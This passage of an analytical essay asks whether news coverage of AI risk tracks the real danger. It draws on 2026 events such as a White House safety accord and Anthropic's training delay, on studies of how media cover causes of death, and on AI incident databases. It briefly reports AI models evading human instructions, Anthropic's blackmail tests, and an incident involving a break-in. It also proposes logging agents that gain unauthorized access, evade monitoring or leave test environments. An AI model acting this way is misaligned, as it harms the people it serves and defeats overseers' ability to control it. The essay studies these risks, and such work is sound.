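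Trent gives a commercial explanation, that talk of existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic and that a slower race would protect its position. Critics had said something similar in June. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic's post appeared days after the company filed confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because a company that files in June and sells shares in November will make almost any statement that year close to some step in the process.

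### What the White House did

On September 29 President Trump gathered the heads of AI companies at the White House to sign a safety accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to one page of commitments, including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

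The accord followed two months of heavy coverage, and the meeting probably wouldn't have happened without the summer's incidents. But the coverage didn't lead the administration to impose strict regulation, the outcome that people who think the news exaggerates the danger might have feared. Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to Basu, and a voluntary accord let him respond to the alarm without slowing anyone down. It also suited companies that preferred self-regulation to a new law.

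Trump's policy towards China was similarly mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal in early October, although Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Vinh Nguyen had predicted in July that the two governments would not reach any agreement until a major incident forced them to. Despite its coverage, the Hugging Face incident evidently wasn't large enough to force one.

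Trump's disagreement with Amodei and with senators in both parties also allows a test of the indexing hypothesis, which holds that reporters follow elite debate. If that is right, news stories that autumn should have quoted both sceptics and worried sources more often, even in weeks without a new incident. Researchers could check this by comparing whom reporters quoted before and after the September essay.

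### A training delay that no incident prompted

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mostly to improve its security and alignment. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", and there was no credible concern that one had occurred. Amodei wrote that the company acted proactively to hold itself to a higher standard.

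This is evidence against the idea that companies simply give in to press outcry after something goes wrong, and against the idea that they slow down only when caught. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the decision required a competitive sacrifice.

Amodei's denial that an incident had prompted the delay does not rule out that months of public pressure had influenced him. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that pressure on the industry to slow down had grown in recent months as models appeared to evade human instructions. In September Amodei had named the Hugging Face incident as a reason for slowing down, so it could have shaped the higher standard without triggering this delay. He also had an interest in denying that there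 had been another incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when such news would have been especially unwelcome.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way coverage can influence companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, favourable coverage of a cautious company may put more pressure on its rivals than frightening coverage of an accident.

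Outsiders can't easily check whether coverage changes how AI companies act, because they see only the incidents and decisions that companies disclose. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They could compare how the company handles incidents that reach the press with how it handles equally serious ones that don't.

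## Whether coverage follows the actual danger

If news coverage can influence what AI companies disclose and what legislators investigate, it matters whether coverage rises and falls with the actual danger. Nobody can check this directly for catastrophic AI risk. Researchers have been able to check it for causes of death, because death certificates record the harm regardless of news coverage.

### Deaths and headlines

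*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which Combs and Slovic (1979) read alternate months of two newspapers, on opposite coasts of the United States, over a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents did, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. A homicide was therefore roughly 300 times as likely as a death from disease to produce an article, and the article was usually more than twice as long.

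The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covered 15 causes that accounted for 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets had very similar priorities, so their politics can't explain the mismatch.

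In 2023, terrorism received over 18,000 times its share of coverage in the *New York Times*, but this figure overstates the mismatch. The deaths counted were the 16 caused by terrorists in the United States, while the articles counted included those about terrorism in foreign conflicts, as Acisu (2025) explains in the accompanying methodology, which has the same title. Hamas attacked Israel that year. Even if only one in a hundred of the articles had concerned attacks in the United States, terrorism would still have received about 180 times its share.

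A single year is also a poor guide to a hazard that kills thousands in one day and then hardly anyone for years. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe a study by Calvin Isch that largely avoids this problem. Its 823,406 articles run from 1999 to 2020, a period that includes the September 11 attacks. American outlets published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

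Newspapers still have reasons not to match their coverage to the death rate. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, but a paper that reported this every morning would lose readers. A murder also raises questions that a heart attack doesn't, such as who did it and whether the police could have prevented it.

For AI, it matters more whether coverage changes when the danger does. Our World in Data cites research, including Isch's, in which changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. News about COVID-19 likewise stayed negative when cases were falling.

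Distorted coverage doesn't necessarily give readers distorted beliefs. Combs and Slovic found that people's estimates of how many Americans died of each cause correlated closely with the number of deaths reported in newspapers (.89 and .85 after allowing for the true numbers). Textbooks have repeated for decades that news coverage distorts our sense of what kills people, but Slovic and colleagues cautioned that public opinion might be influencing the newspapers instead.

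Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original American data together with later German and Swiss studies. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three countries. But people reliably overestimated those causes only in the original data, and the combined evidence suggested no such bias. The samples were small, at 45 to 85 people each. Further analysis suggests that people judge how common a cause of death is mainly from cases among people they know. Nobody knows anyone who has died in an AI catastrophe, so readers can't check AI coverage against such cases.

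People may also worry too much about a danger they estimate correctly. In a 2024 survey, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. Some of that gap probably exists because people in dangerous neighborhoods pay more attention to crime news.

### Twenty years of American risk news

Most studies of risk coverage examine one scare at a time, which makes it hard to tell how unusual that scare was. For *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) instead collected 271,854 articles from 17 American outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "safety".

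They then looked for *signal events*, which they defined as bursts of risk news far above the usual level for a subject. They found 14, including the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima disaster and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. These events received 40 days of coverage on average but accounted for only about 3% of the articles. Most risk news was about ordinary matters such as crime, court cases and sports injuries.

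Technology made up 6% of the articles. The only technology story in two decades to count as a signal event was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which killed seven astronauts. Large data breaches at companies such as Yahoo and Equifax produced only moderate bursts of coverage. Even the Ebola scare of 2014 did not reach the threshold for a signal event.

During the pandemic, risk news rose by 72% overall, but coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health declined. Opioid coverage fell even though drug overdoses killed more Americans in 2020 than in any earlier year. Editors could reasonably defend this because COVID-19 was killing more people. But a war or an epidemic could reduce coverage of AI in the same way, and readers would be mistaken to conclude that AI had become less dangerous.

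This is also some of the best evidence that coverage of one danger can displace coverage of another, as people who call extinction a distraction believe. But the story that displaced the others was a pandemic, and AI extinction has never received close to that much coverage.

Bryce and colleagues identified signal events by the amount of coverage alone, so their method can show that a burst of coverage was unusual, but not whether it was bigger than the danger warranted.

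### Amplified compared with what?

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, raised this problem as soon as the social amplification framework appeared. In *Should Social Amplification of Risk Be Counteracted?* (Rip, 1988), he objected that the word "amplification" presupposes a true risk against which to measure the public's reaction, just as an amplifier needs an original signal to make louder. In practice, the experts' estimate tends to serve as the "true" risk, so public alarm that exceeds it counts as distortion even when the experts are wrong.

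The framework's defenders replied that it describes how messages change, so it doesn't require a single true baseline. They considered an expert's estimate one more message that people can dispute, but added that hazards have real consequences whatever anyone believes about them.

This is a good defense of the framework, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether AI news exaggerates. Experiments can show that an article raised perceived risk, but to say that it exaggerated the danger, researchers would also need to know how large the danger is. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of AI articles in the 27-country study, and without a measure of the hazard, that could be far too much or far too little. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still complain that they lack clear criteria for judging whether amplification has occurred.

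### Why incident counts can't settle it

An *incident database*, a public catalogue of harms or near misses involving AI, is a weak baseline for judging news coverage when it is compiled from news stories. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. Volunteers compile it largely from news stories, and the OECD's monitor also relies on the news. If reporters miss a harm, it will usually be missing from these databases too.

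The database is compiled from news stories, but it can also influence later coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, recount that a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* covered the post under a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

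Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, explain why even a complete list of news reports couldn't measure risk. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give AI agents twice as many tasks as they did a year earlier, and that reporters' growing interest in AI raises the share of harms they report by a quarter.

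| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI agents | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Total harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 20% | 25% |
| Reports | 20 | 50 |

Reports increase by a factor of 2.5, although each task is as dangerous as before. Total harm has doubled, which is a problem, but someone who saw only the reports would think it had grown more. They might also conclude that the technology was becoming less safe. If engineers had halved the harm rate in the second year, reports would still have risen from 20 to 25.

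News coverage can also hide a growing danger. If AI became twice as harmful per task, but reporters lost interest and covered half the share of harms they used to, the number of reports would stay the same.

For driverless cars, there is a measure of danger that doesn't depend on journalists. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collision counts with the driverless car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

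The number of incidents in the database hardly moved with the number of collisions the state recorded. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. The database contained no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state recorded at least one collision every month. The study also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

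This appears to be the most direct test so far of whether news about AI harm follows the harm itself, and the match is poor. But the test is somewhat unfair to reporters. The state's records include minor collisions that no newspaper needs to cover, and the news-based list includes a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. A comparison limited to Californian crashes that injured someone might show a closer match.

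Statistical corrections don't solve the problem either. Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of publicity about deepfakes by adjusting for how often people searched Google for them. But people also search more when a danger grows, so the adjustment may hide some of the real danger too. They concluded that such models are inadequate on their own, and proposed that expert panels use them as one source of evidence among several.

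### A danger with no frequency

Driverless cars at least crash often enough to count. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and the absence of one so far says little about the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe each year is *p*, and it doesn't change, then the chance of four years without one is

$$(1-p)^4$$

If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were 10%, the world would still have had a 66% chance of avoiding one in the four years since ChatGPT's release, and at one in a million it would have been almost certain to avoid one. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore strong evidence only against very high estimates of the risk, and the risk may be changing as AI becomes more capable, so people judging the danger have to rely on indirect evidence.

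Expert opinion is the most common measure of the actual danger. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public on 71 possible effects of AI. The experts generally considered these effects more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The scenarios ranged from AI creating jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat, so the average gap is weak evidence that the news has made the public too fearful of catastrophe.

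Experts disagree too much about the risk of catastrophe to provide a baseline for judging coverage. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Whether a newspaper looks complacent or alarmist therefore depends on whose assessment is used.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts, either. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. AI researchers estimating the odds of extinction lack two advantages the engineers had, familiar materials and a result they could check. They also read the news, so their estimates aren't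 completely independent of the coverage they would be used to judge.

*Capability evaluations*, which test what an AI model can do, have the advantage of coming from laboratories instead of newsrooms. Researchers can repeat them on each new model to see whether dangerous abilities are growing. But people disagree about what the results imply. Anthropic's blackmail tests, for example, did not establish how often such behavior would occur in normal use. The danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and whether anyone would notice it misbehaving.

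Evaluations also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. In an experiment on car trouble, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked students to estimate how often various problems prevent a car from starting, using a diagram of the main causes. Students who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Those who saw a version with half of the causes missing should have assigned about 47%, but they assigned only twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. Someone who reads that a model passed a long list of safety tests may likewise give too little thought to what isn't on the list.

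The remaining substitute is the near miss. Abraham and colleagues suggest that less severe incidents may precede every serious one, and because near misses are more common than disasters, researchers could count them. But people have to agree on what counts as a near miss. Olle Haggstrom considered the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far, while Cal Newport saw nothing fundamentally surprising in it. They mostly agree on what happened but differ on how close it came to something worse, which no record of the event can settle.

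The number of known near misses, like that of other incidents, also depends on what companies detect and disclose. The public learned of this one because two companies chose to disclose it, and a company that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than a careless one.

The substitutes would be more convincing if they agreed. If worried and unworried experts both raised their risk estimates in the same year that AI systems' dangerous abilities grew and near misses per task increased, it would be reasonable to conclude that the hazard had increased. If coverage fell during that year, critics who say the news plays down the risk would have a strong case.

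### When a warning works

A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm, even when there are good records of harm. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that most websites use, and word of it leaks before every site can install the fix. News reports warn that attackers using AI could strike within hours.

Many website owners install the fix at once, and some take their sites offline until they do. A week later, attackers have broken into a few decoy servers that a researcher left vulnerable, but nobody has reported mass attacks.

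The decoys would show that the flaw was real and that attackers were using it, though the coverage might look exaggerated compared with the damage. There may have been little damage because website owners read the warnings and acted on them. Attackers may also have been less capable than people feared, or some successful attacks may not yet have come to light.

The damage alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because the warning may have affected it. A better test would compare websites that installed the fix promptly with similar ones that didn't. If attackers largely ignored the unprotected sites too, the fear was excessive. If they broke into many of them, the warning was justified and probably prevented much harm.

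People who warn of a danger can suffer for it when nothing happens. In the 1970s, leading biologists publicly warned of a remote chance that experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, would create dangerous new organisms. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which the public first praised the scientists for acting responsibly. Then "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and critics later vilified the scientists who had urged caution. The publicity may have been excessive, as the account suggests, but the scientists had also restrained their own research, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show how dangerous unrestrained research would have been.

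The same difficulty will affect any judgment of AI coverage. If frightening stories lead companies to pause training and improve their monitoring, and no catastrophe follows, critics can call the stories hype, and their writers can say the coverage helped. Both will need evidence about what would have happened without the stories.

### A test that doesn't depend on the news

A fair test of whether coverage follows danger requires a record of dangerous events that doesn't depend on news reports. AI companies could log every time an agent gains unauthorized access, evades monitoring or leaves its test environment, along with the total hours that agents were running. Outside evaluators would check the logs for omissions, then rate the severity of each event from a plain description, without knowing how much coverage it had received.

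Meanwhile, a separate group of researchers would count news stories about loss of control each month and rate how dangerous they made AI seem. The logs would stay confidential for perhaps six months, except in emergencies, because publishing them immediately would generate the coverage the researchers were trying to measure.

If coverage follows the danger, it should rise and fall with the number of serious events per hour of use. If it exaggerates the danger, coverage might grow while that rate stays flat. If it understates the danger, the rate might climb for months with little coverage. Researchers could also compare equally severe events that received very different amounts of coverage, which would help show what reporters respond to besides the danger.

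The logs would measure near misses, not the chance of extinction. To connect the two, worried and skeptical experts could write down beforehand what they expected the logs to show. Someone who believes that control becomes harder as models improve might expect serious evasions per hour to rise with each new generation. Someone who considers these events ordinary engineering faults might expect them to fall as companies fix the faults. The results wouldn't prove either person right about catastrophe, but they would show who better predicted the systems' behavior. Researchers could then give that person's estimate of the hazard more weight when judging the coverage.

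No such log exists for AI agents. The Californian collision records are the nearest equivalent, and the news-based count was almost useless for tracking monthly changes in them. The research on causes of death supports the same conclusion. Both give good reason to doubt that coverage follows catastrophic AI risk closely, but because they concern ordinary harms, they don't show whether that risk gets too much or too little coverage.

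The history of AI coverage is weaker evidence. AI models became more capable every year from 2023 to 2026, while prominent warnings of extinction came in bursts, in the spring of 2023 and the late summer of 2026. If the hazard grows with capability, coverage probably didn't follow it closely between those bursts. But safeguards also changed, and nobody has published a monthly count of extinction stories for the whole period.

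The Hugging Face incident provides another comparison, over a much shorter period. OpenAI had its first warning signs about seven weeks before the public heard of the break-in. The danger grew during those weeks without any news coverage. Coverage was heaviest in late August and September, more than a month after that attack had ended.
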